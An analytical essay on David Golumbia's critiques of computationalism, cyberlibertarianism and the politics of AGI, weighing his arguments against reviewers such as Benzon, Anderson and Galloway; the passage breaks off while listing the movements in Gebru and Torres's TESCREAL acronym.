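# David Golumbia's critique of AI, AGI and longtermism as cyberlibertarianism

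## Golumbia's work and his argument against computationalism

David Golumbia (1963–2023) was an American scholar of literature and digital media who argued that common beliefs about computers serve right-wing politics. He taught English, media studies and linguistics at the University of Virginia, then moved in 2010 to Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU), where he worked until his death. VCU's faculty page, *David Golumbia*, lists a degree from Oberlin College, a doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania and research interests that include literary theory, philosophy and linguistics. According to the University of Virginia (2009), he had also worked as a software designer for more than ten years, and Masters of Media's *Book Review* (2011) mentions his work on programs for banks and stock exchanges.

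Golumbia wrote three books. In *The Cultural Logic of Computation* (2009), he attacked the idea that minds and societies work like computers. *The Politics of Bitcoin* (2016) is a short polemic about the politics of Bitcoin's software. *Cyberlibertarianism* (2024), published after his death, is about the belief that digital technology brings freedom by itself and that democratic governments should not oversee it. De Boever, in *In Memoriam*, regards the Bitcoin book as a first sketch of *Cyberlibertarianism*. Golumbia also wrote essays on artificial general intelligence and ChatGPT.

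Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to do most or all intellectual tasks at least as well as people, though researchers have not agreed on a definition. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, or the chief one. A large language model is a system trained on very large amounts of text to continue and produce text; ChatGPT runs on such models. Golumbia's 2009 book is older than both ChatGPT and the word "longtermism". The closest it comes to these topics is its criticism of what Golumbia calls Strong AI, the project of building a machine that thinks as people do.

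### The steps of the argument

Computationalism is Golumbia's name for the belief that minds, language and society are at bottom computation, and for the practices people build on that belief. Marilyn Lombardi, who reviewed the book for American Scientist (2010), glossed it as the view that computation can explain and manage most human experience, grave social problems included. The argument goes roughly like this:

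1. Computationalists reduce mind, language and society to computation.
2. Both the rhetoric about computers and the machines themselves spread that way of thinking.
3. Corporations, governments and schools that adopt it as a working philosophy gain power over the people they count and sort.
4. So citizens should bring computing networks under democratic control.

Golumbia's main example of the rhetoric is *The World Is Flat* (2005), in which the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman argues that ten "forces", nearly all of them information technology, have given power to individuals across the globe. Golumbia finds that most of the ten are corporate tools, such as workflow software, offshoring and Wal-Mart's supply chains. He argues that these level the market for firms but leave workers with more competition and less protection.

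Golumbia's example of how computers shape thought is the game *Age of Empires II*. A player picks one of 18 civilisations, each with fixed advantages (the Britons' shepherds work 25 per cent faster), and every civilisation advances through the same stages to an "Imperial Age". Golumbia thinks that anyone who plays for long enough absorbs a picture of history as a contest for resources between self-contained peoples. In *Cultural Illogic*, a hostile review, Auerbach replied that the same complaint would apply to Monopoly or chess. The objection is fair, because Golumbia's argument requires this effect to come from the computer in particular.

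Golumbia's argument about language is stronger. Almost all programming languages use English words, and people who write in other scripts have to give up part of their own language to use computers. This pressure works whatever people believe. But it spreads English, and a further argument is needed to show that it also spreads the belief that the mind is a computer.

### Putnam and the computer model of the mind

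The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave that belief a precise philosophical form in papers that began in 1960, proposing that mental states are like the states of a program. His model was the Turing machine, an imaginary device with a paper tape for memory and a finite table of rules. For each combination of the machine's current state and the symbol it is reading, a rule specifies what the machine writes, which way it moves along the tape and which state it enters next. These rules completely define each state.

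Putnam suggested that a mental state such as a pain or a belief is defined entirely by what causes it, how it changes other states and what behaviour follows. Philosophers call this view functionalism. A drinks machine that charges two coins for a can has states of this kind. In state A, a coin moves it to state B. In state B, a coin releases a can and returns it to state A. Being in state B just means being one coin away from releasing a can, whether the mechanism is steel or plastic.

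In his chapter on functionalism, Golumbia quotes Putnam's later summary of the doctrine and adds that if functionalists were right, a close enough look at the brain would reveal a binary mechanism. This goes further than Putnam did. Functionalism was attractive because it held that the hardware does not matter, so a functionalist does not need to find ones and zeros in the brain. The philosopher Piccinini also warns against conflating functionalism with computationalism, since a critic has to know which of them a given piece of evidence counts against.

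Putnam later gave the theory up, and Shagrir (2005), in *The Rise And Fall Of Computational Functionalism*, holds him largely responsible for its demise. Two of Putnam's arguments did much to discredit it. One is a thought experiment about a planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical make-up from water. Someone on Earth and a double on the other planet, both ignorant of chemistry, could be in exactly the same internal states, including program states. Yet the person on Earth would be thinking about water and the double about the other liquid, so the program state does not determine what a thought is about.

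The other argument concerns what it takes to run a program. Putnam argued that any ordinary physical object passes through a long series of distinct physical states, and that one can always pair these with the successive states of any finite program. By that standard a rock runs every program, and if running the right program were enough for having a mind, the rock would have one. Defenders of the computer model answer that a real implementation must also behave correctly on inputs it never receives, which a rock would not. This reply has some force against the rock example but doesn't address the water example.

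Golumbia has good grounds for treating strict computationalism as partly discredited. A weaker claim, that brains compute among other things, survives Putnam's arguments. Golumbia's own counter-thesis is broader: "The brain is analog; language is analog; society and politics are analog." He means that they come in degrees and have fuzzy edges. Benzon (2016), in *Golumbia Fails to Understand Chomsky, Computation, and Computational Linguistics*, objects that analog is not the opposite of computing, because engineers can build analog computers and digital ones routinely approximate gradual quantities. The objection is correct, but Golumbia can still make the more modest point that something is lost when an institution forces fuzzy things into fixed categories.

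Golumbia also argues that the doctrine has a political origin. He writes on the chapter's second page that in the 1950s the American military and American industry promoted computation as the underlying matter of the whole social world, which they could then bring under central control. That might explain why the computer model attracted money and followers, but it has no bearing on whether the model is true.

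### Claritas and the power to sort people

The book's most detailed example of an institution run on computational lines is PRIZM, a marketing system sold by Claritas, a company founded by the sociologist Jonathan Robbin. PRIZM divided American consumers into 14 groups and 66 segments, largely by postal code. "Young Digerati" were affluent, highly educated people in fashionable districts on the urban fringe. "Big City Blues" covered poorer inner-city households, half of them Latino, where more than 40 per cent of people had not finished high school. Businesses, charities and political campaigns bought the system to decide whom to address and how, and they typically could not see individuals within a segment.

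Golumbia points out that the categories are openly racial, although the country's official rhetoric is multicultural. People can change their segment only by moving house, and few know that they have one. The law also does little to restrict segmentation. Rules against redlining, the refusal of mortgages to black neighbourhoods, are aimed at lenders who discriminate by race, but a segment combines race with income, housing and schooling. Golumbia doubts that legislators could write a rule to cover it.

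Golumbia's argument is weakest in its evidence that these systems affect people. He claims that services like PRIZM in many ways determine the commercial, financial and even political circumstances of people's lives, but he supports this with Claritas's own advertising copy, which shows how the company described people, not what happened to them afterwards. He gives no source at all for his claim that health insurers used models to pick out the patients whom it would be most profitable to refuse, even after counting the cost of the resulting lawsuits. *The Cultural Logic of Computation*, a sympathetic review in PopMatters, adds that an employee who turns down a legitimate claim can say that the computer decided, which seems right whatever the numbers are.

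The example illustrates a more general argument about relative power. Defenders of computers point out that they make individuals more capable, and Golumbia agrees. But he asks what a 50 per cent boost is worth to someone at the bottom of society if the top tenth gets a three- or fourfold one. With these figures, which are only illustrative, everyone gains, but the ratio between top and bottom at least doubles. Those at the bottom therefore lose influence where it depends on outweighing other people, as in a wage dispute or an election.

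His later examples from finance fit his argument less well. *Playing with Rules*, a 2010 reply to a reviewer, discusses Long-Term Capital Management, a 1990s hedge fund that borrowed enormous sums because its simulations rated its bets as safe. The models relied on a high correlation between the two sides of its trades, and the fund collapsed when that correlation dropped to 80 per cent. Trusting computation completely ruined the fund rather than making it more powerful. The case better supports a different complaint, that outsiders cannot inspect such models and even insiders may not understand them.

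Golumbia then turns to democratic control, arguing mostly by analogy. He says that governments built or owned the railways, the electricity grid and the highways, or else the public soon recognised that a few owners might use them to dominate everyone else. He complains that hardly anyone reasons this way about computing, although it reaches further into private life. Surveillance worries him chiefly as a political matter, and he argues that citizens would have less to fear from the tools if they could really supervise their governments. He doesn't say what control of the networks would look like in practice. Lombardi noted that he confines himself to critique and wished he had considered peer-to-peer networks or encryption as forms of resistance.

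### The dispute over Chomsky

Golumbia gives the linguist Noam Chomsky a large part in his account of computationalism. In the 1950s Chomsky described grammars as formal systems of rules and ranked them by what they can generate. A context-free grammar can match any number of opening brackets with the same number of closing ones, which a regular grammar, the most limited kind, cannot do. Context-sensitive grammars can generate more, and unrestricted grammars match the power of a Turing machine. Linguists call this ranking the Chomsky hierarchy. Golumbia argues that by placing human and logical languages on a single scale, Chomsky encouraged others to think of language as something a computer could take over. He also finds it telling that Chomsky, a political anarchist, built a "hierarchy", a word Golumbia associates with ordered power.

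Benzon, who studied under the computational linguist David Hays, thinks this is confused. The hierarchy ranks abstract rule systems by the range of languages they can generate. It gives no grammar authority over another, so an opponent of social hierarchy can use it without contradiction. Benzon also rejects Golumbia's claim that computational linguistics is "almost indistinguishable" from Chomsky's school. Chomsky studied computation in the abstract, while computational linguists had to make programs run on real machines with limited time and storage. Work on machine translation began before Chomsky published *Syntactic Structures* in 1957, and groups at the RAND Corporation and at Berkeley used quite different models of grammar.

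Golumbia also speculated that funding for machine translation dried up in the late 1960s partly because of Chomsky's opposition to the Vietnam War. The usual explanation is that the government stopped funding the research because an official committee, which included Hays, reported in 1966 that it had not delivered.

Benzon is right on these points, although he admits to having read only part of the book. Golumbia has a partial defence, because he acknowledged that Chomsky thought machine translation hopeless, and his claim is about what other people did with Chomsky's work. In the 2010 reply he also called Chomsky's political writing authentically leftist and applied the charge of rightism only to the linguistics. But his evidence for that charge is a guess, which he himself calls speculation, that conservative think tanks would turn out to like Chomsky's theory of language.

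According to the table of contents, the Chomsky chapter fills 28 of the book's roughly 226 pages, about an eighth. Auerbach says that Golumbia devotes a quarter of the book to Chomsky, which is close only if the chapter on functionalism is included. If the Chomsky chapter fails, Golumbia loses his main account of how the computer model came to dominate universities, and much of the link he draws between academic theory and the state. His discussions of PRIZM and Friedman and his argument about relative power would be unaffected. Doubts about his reliability extend beyond the chapter, however. Auerbach lists other slips, such as placing Leibniz before Descartes, and Benzon concluded that he could not trust Golumbia on subjects that Benzon himself knew less well.

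Golumbia makes a better argument about language in a later chapter, and it relies little on Chomsky. In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed that a Chinese book is really an English book in a "Chinese code", which a computer might crack as wartime machines had cracked ciphers. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had already told him that the boundaries of words were too vague for this. Weaver replied that a vocabulary of 2,000 words yields only four million two-word combinations, which he considered manageable. Golumbia observes that counting combinations does not make the boundaries of words any less vague.

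He added that events had proved Wiener exactly right, and that there were good reasons to doubt computers would ever speak human language. This forecast was wrong, since large language models translate and converse fluently. But their builders trained neural networks on ordinary text without first writing down the universal language that Weaver hoped to find, so the criticism of Weaver's method has held up better than the prediction. The book is also an awkward basis for criticizing current AI because, as Auerbach noticed, Golumbia treated neural networks as less politically suspect than systems built on explicit symbols and rules, even though companies already used neural networks for the data mining he feared.

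### Why the claims about minds and politics are separate

Even if Putnam was right in the 1960s that the mind is a program, Claritas would still sort people by postal code into categories they cannot see or contest, and citizens would have the same reasons to want oversight. And if Golumbia is right that minds are nothing like computers, it does not follow that a government should own or regulate the networks. A libertarian could accept the whole case against functionalism and still want the state kept out, perhaps believing that officials are as bad as programmers at fitting people into categories.

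People combine these views in different ways. Golumbia himself says that Chomsky combined a formal theory of language with left-wing politics. Benzon spent years working on computational models of language but denies believing that calculation could account for the whole social world.

Golumbia would resist the separation. In the 2010 reply he treats Chomsky's insistence that his science and his politics are unrelated as itself an example of right-wing academic discourse. One reasonable idea here is that people who already picture society as a calculation may be slower to object when an institution makes calculations about them. But this is a causal claim, and it could hold whether the picture is true or false. To support it, Golumbia would need evidence that people who believe in the computer model accept less oversight than people who do not, which the reviews, games and advertising copy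 he relies on cannot provide.

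## What cyberlibertarianism means and how well the argument holds

The political theorist Langdon Winner introduced "cyberlibertarianism" in a 1997 keynote at a computer ethics conference in Rotterdam. Vagle, in *Taking the Politics of Technology Seriously*, quotes his definition of it as a collection of ideas that links "ecstatic enthusiasm for electronically mediated forms of living" to right-wing libertarian views of freedom, society and economics. Libertarians think governments should do little beyond protecting people and their property. Winner worried about the enthusiasts' radical individualism, free-market economics and conviction that technology was advancing by its own logic and everyone had to keep up.

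Winner also asked whether the promised democratization would benefit everybody or just the owners of the latest equipment, in a passage that Fernhout (2010) reposted in *Langdon Winner's homepage essay on cyberlibertarianism*. Enthusiasts liked to say that cyberspace belonged to "the people", but Vagle writes that in practice this meant private ownership, chiefly by technology and telecommunications companies.

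Winner used the term "cyberlibertarianism" to describe people who held libertarian views, but Golumbia stretched it to cover a much larger group who do not. In *Ciberlibertarismo* (2015), an essay published in Spanish, he sums up the belief in the deliberately vague slogan that computerization will set you free. He admits that few of the people who act on this belief would call themselves cyberlibertarians.

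His definitions also shifted. *The Politics of Bitcoin* (2016) defines cyberlibertarianism as something like the belief that "freedom will emerge inherently from the increasing development of digital technology", so that regulating the technology must work against freedom. In *Cyberlibertarianism* (2024), its core is the belief that "digital technology is or should be beyond the oversight of democratic governments". The later definition keeps the hostility to regulation but drops the prediction it was based on. A company that opposes regulation but doesn't expect its products to make anyone freer is therefore cyberlibertarian only by the later definition.

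*The Politics of Bitcoin* applies the idea to a single piece of software. Bitcoin is a digital currency that runs without a central bank, and its rules cap the number of coins at 21 million. Golumbia traces the ideas behind it from the John Birch Society, an American anti-communist group with conspiracy theories about central banking, to today's anarcho-capitalists, who want markets to replace the state. This is one of his better cases because the political idea is built into the software's rules, not just the talk around it. Whatever users think about central banks, their bitcoins are money that no elected government can issue more of.

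The book is less reliable on the facts. Golumbia wrote that Bitcoin let people donate to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, when American law forbade such donations. Patrick Anderson, who studies WikiLeaks and the pro-encryption activists known as cypherpunks, replies in Logos' *David Golumbia’s Cyberlibertarianism* that no law forbade them. PayPal cut WikiLeaks off after the Obama administration wrote to it, and the card companies followed. By Anderson's account, the government got private firms to do what it had little legal power to do itself, which is close to the opposite of the lesson Golumbia drew.

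### How the ideology is supposed to work

Golumbia set out the mechanism in *Cyberlibertarians’ Digital Deletion of the Left* (2013), an essay for the American socialist magazine Jacobin. He starts by asking why, if digital technology promotes democracy and equality, the left declined while the technology spread.

Golumbia's explanation starts with the words "open", "free" and "decentralized", which name things that people on the left generally want. Libertarians use "freedom" more narrowly, to mean the absence of government restrictions, including restrictions on what owners do with their capital. A campaign that describes its own side in these words can therefore recruit people who mean something else by them, and its opponents start the debate looking like defenders of whatever is closed and unfree. The recruits then help defeat some regulation, which directly benefits the companies it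 would have bound. The anti-government right also gains, because the campaign has encouraged its supporters to see the state as a threat to democracy instead of the means by which citizens exercise it.

Golumbia's argument does not depend on anyone lying. He borrows from Philip Mirowski, a historian of economics, who describes neoliberalism (the programme of extending markets and limiting democratic governments' power over them) as a set of Russian dolls. People in an outer doll need not know what the people further in want. Members of the Tea Party, the American protest movement against taxes and government spending, supplied votes and anger that helped wealthy backers weaken environmental enforcement, though many members might not have wanted that. Golumbia thinks cyberlibertarianism is another outer doll. In the preface to his 2024 book, he says it would be wrong to treat the crowds who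 attack copyright online as plotting to enrich some company.

Some of Golumbia's examples give his argument less support than he wants. The activist Carl Malamud campaigned for free access to the filings that American companies make with the stock market regulator, and Golumbia says that investors and traders became the main users. He adds that Zillow, a property listings company, draws heavily on public records. These examples show that companies profit from open data, but haulage firms also profit from public roads, and in 2009 Golumbia himself cited the highways as an example of what democratic control can achieve.

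### The campaign against the Stop Online Piracy Act

The mechanism is easier to judge in the case of the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), which Golumbia raised in 2013, in 2015 and again in his last book. SOPA was a bill in the US House of Representatives, with a Senate counterpart called PIPA, aimed at foreign websites that distributed pirated films and music. It would have required payment companies and advertising networks to stop dealing with offending sites. On 18 January 2012, Wikipedia, Reddit and many other sites went offline in protest, and within days Congress shelved both bills.

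In Golumbia's reading, events went as the theory predicts. Campaigners talked about censorship and internet freedom, people from across the political spectrum joined them, and the regulation failed. Google, which earns money from other people's films and music through YouTube, avoided new obligations. In the Jacobin essay, he says Google supported and even coordinated the opposition.

The Publishers Weekly review of *Cyberlibertarianism* (2024) complains that the book credits Google with leading the campaign but explains neither what the company did nor what the evidence is. A post on Copyhype, a blog that favours strong copyright, provides some evidence of Google's involvement. According to the post, the software organization Mozilla facilitated a planning meeting in early November 2011, and one campaigner later acknowledged that Google and Reddit took part. By the same account, however,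 the founders of a small activist group, Fight for the Future, called in to pitch a protest in which websites would shut down. This places Google's involvement more than two months before the blackout, but it falls well short of showing that the company ran the campaign.

Yochai Benkler, a legal scholar whom Golumbia counts among the cyberlibertarians, gives most of the credit to users. In *Seven Lessons from SOPA/PIPA/Megaupload* he accepts that Silicon Valley's lobbying was important, but he places the turning point in the boycott that made the web company GoDaddy drop its support for the bills, in letters to Congress, and in the debate among hundreds of Wikipedia editors before the site closed for a day.

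It is also unclear that "companies" won. In *Some Lessons Learned From The Fight Against SOPA/PIPA* (2022), Benkler calls the bills a favour to one of the most powerful business lobbies in Washington, and says that industry lawyers could have triggered the penalties without going to court. The media theorist Alexander Galloway, whose *The Uses of Disorder* (2024) is the most substantial defence of Golumbia's book, agrees with Golumbia that the campaign served Silicon Valley at Hollywood's expense, but adds, "Whoever wins, we lose." Golumbia half concedes the point. He wrote in 2013 that the campaign served some corporate agendas while attacking others, and in 2015 that the film and music industries are only a small part of corporate capital. But one industry's victory over another is a weaker result than his theory requires, and it is hard to see what the anti-government right gained from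 the defeat of bills with backers in both parties.

People also did not need cyberlibertarian beliefs to oppose SOPA. Jacobin's *The Google Vanguard* (2012) attacks it from the left, arguing that ever stricter enforcement of intellectual property is building an economy in which owners live off rents. Someone who thinks this wants the state to stop enforcing one privilege, but may want it to do much more in other areas. A writer for the Internet Governance Project observed that a person can be an "Internet exceptionalist", who would give the network a special status and territorial governments a smaller role, without having utopian hopes for it. That position does fall under Golumbia's 2024 definition of cyberlibertarianism. The campaign against SOPA could include both kinds of supporter, and its success does not show how many there were of each.

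### "Syncretic", "inchoate" and the problem of testing

Golumbia calls cyberlibertarianism "syncretic" because it claims to go beyond left and right, a claim he associates with fascist efforts to recruit on the left. One of his examples is the journalist Glenn Greenwald, who praised the left-wing Democrat Dennis Kucinich for seeking an alliance with the libertarian Republican Ron Paul against an extension of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law passed after the attacks of September 2001. Anderson replies that this was an ordinary coalition about one law. He also points out that Golumbia, when defending the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), praises bipartisanship as "the real form of cooperation in democracies". This criticism seems fair. If some cross-party alliances are sinister and others are democratic, Golumbia needs a way to tell them apart that doesn't depend on whether he supports the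 bill.

"Inchoate" is the more important word. Golumbia means that leading cyberlibertarians often decline to show their politics openly, which helps explain how followers can serve the right without knowing it. Anderson says that the book never explains the term further, and that Golumbia uses it to excuse not reading his opponents. The book spends some forty pages on Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked National Security Agency (NSA) documents in 2013, without citing anything he wrote, although he has published a memoir. People do misdescribe their own politics, but a critic must establish what they profess before showing that their actions differ from it.

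The resulting concept is very difficult to test. An enthusiast who quotes Ayn Rand, the novelist of free-market individualism, supports the thesis, but one who votes for the left and wants Google broken up can also fit it, as someone who serves cyberlibertarianism unwittingly. According to a review essay in Compact, employees in the technology industry gave Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign 60 dollars for every dollar they gave Donald Trump's. Most people would count that against calling the industry's politics right-wing, but Golumbia's theory can easily accommodate it. He also had an explanation for readers who remained unpersuaded. According to Galloway, he believed that cyberculture lets people accept the evidence rationally and still believe the opposite. That may be true, but anyone could explain resistance to their theory in the same way.

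This objection applies much more to Golumbia's claims about people than to his claims about effects. A researcher can find out whether a campaign blocked a rule, and which firms profited, without knowing what anybody secretly believes. The SOPA case shows that the answer can be mixed, as one would hope of a testable claim.

Anderson's complaint about undefined terms is partly right. He says that the book never defines "democracy" and that it uses "left-wing" and "right-wing" to mean little more than "good" and "bad". *Lefties Contemplate the Pain of "Cyberlibertarianism"*, a response to Golumbia's 2013 essay in the libertarian magazine Reason, had made the related complaint that he misunderstands what being on the left means in America. In the book's preface, however, Golumbia does call equality arguably the defining principle of left politics. This gives him a usable standard, but it doesn't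 always support his conclusions. For example, it is unclear whether stronger copyright enforcement makes people more equal, so opposing SOPA is not obviously right-wing.

### The evidence and the errors

Galloway thinks Golumbia has assembled "a mountain of evidence". Going person by person, the book shows that a sizable number of the leading figures in computing were proud right-wingers, or at least admirers of Rand's kind of libertarianism. Galloway remarks that a list of the socialists and communists would be very short. Golumbia reprints bigoted remarks about black people, Jews and Latinos by one of the leading figures, Tim May, the engineer who wrote the "Crypto Anarchist Manifesto", so he did not neglect primary sources everywhere. Galloway has some sympathy with the other side, since he is interested in open-source software and admits that he blanched at certain details, but his review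 appeared on the website of *boundary 2*, which had also published an extract from the book.

Galloway's reservation is about labels, because many of the people Golumbia attacks are mainstream liberals and call themselves that. Golumbia counts them as cyberlibertarians by using "liberal" in the older sense associated with John Locke, which emphasizes individual liberty, private property and markets. Galloway thinks this works, but he had to go through every step of the reasoning before he grasped the point. He says readers will easily accept the label for Elon Musk or the investor Peter Thiel, but less easily for the writer Cory Doctorow or the researcher danah boyd.

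The difficulty seems more serious than he allows. A liberal in Locke's sense can favour strict privacy laws and the break-up of monopolies, and someone who does is not a cyberlibertarian by the 2024 definition. Biography is also the wrong kind of evidence for part of the thesis. According to the publisher's description, reproduced in Progressive Geographies' *David Golumbia, Cyberlibertarianism* (2025), right-wing ideology was built into the technical construction of the digital world from the start. Showing that requires cases like Bitcoin's fixed supply, where the politics are in the design, rather than evidence that Rand is popular among executives.

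Golumbia also makes mistakes. He cites court cases to argue that Snowden's leaks did not expose any illegal surveillance. In one of them, *United States v. Moalin*, four people convicted of raising money for the Somali militant group al-Shabaab appealed, partly because the NSA had collected telephone records in bulk. Golumbia takes the outcome as a sign that the government did not obtain the records illegally. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in 2020 that the bulk collection had violated the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It upheld the convictions because the records had not tainted the evidence at trial. Anderson points out that the title of the article Golumbia cites states that the collection broke the law.

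Golumbia also wrongly claims that the Ninth Circuit found the collection constitutional in *Hepting v. AT&T*, a suit by the telephone company's customers. His source is about a different suit, *Jewel v. NSA*, and neither case ended in a ruling that the surveillance was constitutional. In *Hepting*, the Ninth Circuit upheld only the statute that gave telephone companies immunity. It did so in 2011, so Anderson is wrong to say that it never ruled on the case. The plaintiffs in *Jewel* lost because they could not show that the programme had harmed them, after the government had withheld the relevant evidence as secret.

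Anderson is not neutral. The book treats scholars of the cypherpunks as an "industry of commentators" and cites one of his articles, whose meaning he says Golumbia reversed. His review is angry throughout, but the court rulings can be checked without relying on him. He also reports following up dozens of other citations and finding similar faults in almost all of them, a much bigger claim that is harder to check. The SOPA argument doesn't depend on the pages about Snowden. Still, critics found slips in Golumbia's 2009 book, so it would be unwise to rely on a factual claim in this one without looking up the footnote.

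### His remedies, and companies that have joined the government

Golumbia wants citizens to decide, through legislatures, regulators and courts, which technologies they will accept. The preface lists licensing, heavy regulation and, for some technologies, abolition. For the details he mostly refers readers to other scholars, including critics of facial recognition who would ban it outright. His proposals are still more specific than his 2009 call for democratic control. Anderson exaggerates in describing the book as promising to convince readers that nearly all digital technology must stop. The preface treats abolition as one approach among several, and the epilogue is titled "Computers without Cyberlibertarianism".

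All these remedies require a government that citizens can trust with them. On encryption, Golumbia reasonably argues that democracies have long allowed the police to search private papers with a valid warrant, and that people who want messages no warrant can open should explain why "privacy" now means something different. But he also asserts that every government must have the power to monitor all of its citizens' telecommunications, and according to Anderson, he cites no source for this.

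Events since Golumbia's death have made the question of trust more pressing. Nearly every major figure in the technology industry stood near the platform at Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The reviewer of Golumbia's book in Compact argues that industry leaders now talk less about freedom and more often ask for light regulation, on the ground that China will otherwise get ahead. The reviewer says they also want contracts, partnerships and favourable treatment for cryptocurrency. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, writes that the technology sector has a duty to support the state that made its rise possible.

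Golumbia's considered view of cyberlibertarianism leaves room for state power, so all this counts less against it as a description of the industry than it would if the term meant hostility to the state. In the 2015 essay he first describes the cyberlibertarian demand as a ban on any government regulation of computers, then corrects himself to say that the demand is for regulation that maximizes economic freedom and the concentration of capital, with companies such as Google and Verizon setting the rules. He had learned from Mirowski that neoliberals do not expect markets to appear naturally and will use political power to construct them. A company that takes public contracts and writes its own rules fits this description rather well. It also fits the 2024 definition, since the reviewer in Compact thinks that much of the Trump-aligned industry wants its partnership with the state without even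 a pretence of democratic accountability.

The missing definition of "democracy" seriously weakens the argument here. American voters elected the government that is granting these favours. If democratic oversight means oversight by elected officials, a decision to leave the companies alone is an exercise of it. Galloway takes Golumbia to have wanted something more demanding, a robust state with strong public institutions and an educated citizenry. The arrangement fails by that standard, but anyone who holds it must say when an elected government's decisions about technology stop being democratic, and a general call to restore democratic control doesn't answer that question.

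Golumbia's explanation of how cyberlibertarianism succeeded holds up less well than his definition of it. He attributed the industry's success to language that won over the left, and warnings about China do not work that way. The Compact essay takes a more mundane explanation from *Gilded Rage*, a book by the journalist Jacob Silverman. Very low interest rates flooded venture capital with money in the 2010s, and when they ended, companies needed government help and found a president willing to make deals. This accounts for the timing, which an ideology from the 1990s cannot explain by itself. Vagle sees the same events as the culmination of a decades-long merger between cyberlibertarianism and far-right plans to hand state functions to the technology industry, with Trump's coalition carrying the result into office. Both may be partly right, because money could explain why the companies turned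 to the government, and ideology could explain what some of them asked for.

If defenders of the thesis treat it as confirmed both when companies avoid government and when they move into it, they need to name some conduct that would count against it. A reasonable candidate would be large technology firms supporting binding rules they did not draft, and continuing to obey them under an administration willing to excuse them.

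## The argument that AGI and longtermism carry right-wing ideas

Golumbia attacked AGI most directly in an essay called "The Great White Robot God: Artificial General Intelligence and White Supremacy". He had published it by 8 April 2019, when the host of the podcast Parallax Views (2019) introduced an interview with him and called the essay recent. The account below relies on the host's written summary of that interview, not on the essay itself. The summary is only a few paragraphs long and gives more of Golumbia's conclusions than his reasons.

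Golumbia said that the New Atheists, a group of writers hostile to religion, and Sam Harris in particular, had prompted the essay. He thought Harris and the biologist Richard Dawkins had become entangled in anti-Muslim rhetoric and the debate about race and IQ, and he saw much the same outlook in Silicon Valley.

The argument seems to be that people who want to build AGI share two views with writers who claim that some races are more intelligent than others. Both groups assume that intelligence is a single, measurable thing that a mind can have more or less of, and both rank reason far above emotion, with an almost religious reverence for it. So, the argument goes, the thinking of much of the technology industry converges with that of the alt-right, the far-right movement that formed online in the 2010s. The host doesn't spell out the assumption about intelligence in his summary and says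 only that AGI "seems to coalesce" with talk of race and IQ, but the argument depends on some such link, and this is the most likely one.

Golumbia's main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the magazine Arc, Yudkowsky set up MIRI's forerunner in 2000 to help bring on the singularity, when technology starts to change too fast for people to follow. Two years earlier he had written, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity." He later decided that AI threatened human existence and began to warn against it. Yudkowsky firmly rejects the alt-right. Golumbia claims only that Yudkowsky's ideas dovetail with it, which is a much weaker charge than calling him a white supremacist and is harder to test.

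In the interview, Golumbia also called the popular idea of AI philosophically incoherent. This fits his long-standing case against computationalism, though the summary doesn't give his reasons. He also dismissed the singularity predicted by the inventor Ray Kurzweil as crankery. *The Prophet*, a New Republic article about Kurzweil, quotes his forecast that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045". Kurzweil's record gives Golumbia some support. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) cites his 2009 claim that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024, which it has not done. But a failed forecast about ageing is weak evidence about what computers will be able to do.

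The summary contains nothing about existential risk or longtermism. Other critics have made detailed arguments about both, and crediting Golumbia with them would be a mistake.

### Whether AGI depends on a theory of general intelligence

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and general intelligence, or *g*, began as a single statistical factor that summarizes this overlap. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) collects the main objections to treating *g* as a real cause of the scores. The most important is that something else could explain them. For example, if good schools improved vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzle-solving separately, scores on all three would rise together with no single ability behind them. Critics also complain that psychologists can validate intelligence tests only against other intelligence tests, and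 that teachers' expectations and racial stereotypes affect some groups' results more than others'.

So Golumbia had good reason to distrust the concept, but accepting *g* doesn't commit anyone to racism. Writers on race and IQ add that differences between the average scores of racial groups are largely innate, and many also say that society should stop trying to reduce them. Someone can accept *g* and reject both claims. The point about reason and emotion is weaker still. The fascists of the 1920s and 1930s openly praised instinct and will above reason, so a high regard for logic doesn't show that someone is close to the far right.

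AGI also doesn't require *g*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine made of a thousand unrelated programs would qualify if it did enough of the work well. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably, a measure that also doesn't depend on how the machines work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates economic definitions like OpenAI's from those based on whether a machine can perform the intellectual tasks a human can. Golumbia's argument may apply to researchers who look for a machine equivalent of *g*, but not to anyone who uses either of these definitions.

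Defining AGI by tasks still requires choosing which tasks matter. OpenAI's definition gives no weight to raising one's own children, because nobody pays for it. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar propose a test in which a machine must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that no definition of AGI can avoid such choices. Their argument seems a better basis for a left-wing critique than the link to IQ, because it is easy to see who might want machines that are good at making money, and the critic doesn't have to prove anything about race.

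Critics can also object to AGI as a research goal without discussing its origins. In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals, partly because it creates an illusion of consensus. People who mean different things by AGI can agree to pursue it without realizing that they disagree.

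### Gebru and Torres on eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published the best-known argument of this kind in 2024, five years after Golumbia's essay. Their word TESCREAL stands for seven movements:

- transhumanism, which would use technology to enhance human beings
- extropianism, an early and optimistic version of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, which looks forward to the singularity
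- cosmism, which hopes that intelligent life will spread through space
- rationalism, here meaning the online community that formed around Yudkowsky
- effective altruism, which tries to use evidence to do the most good
- longtermism

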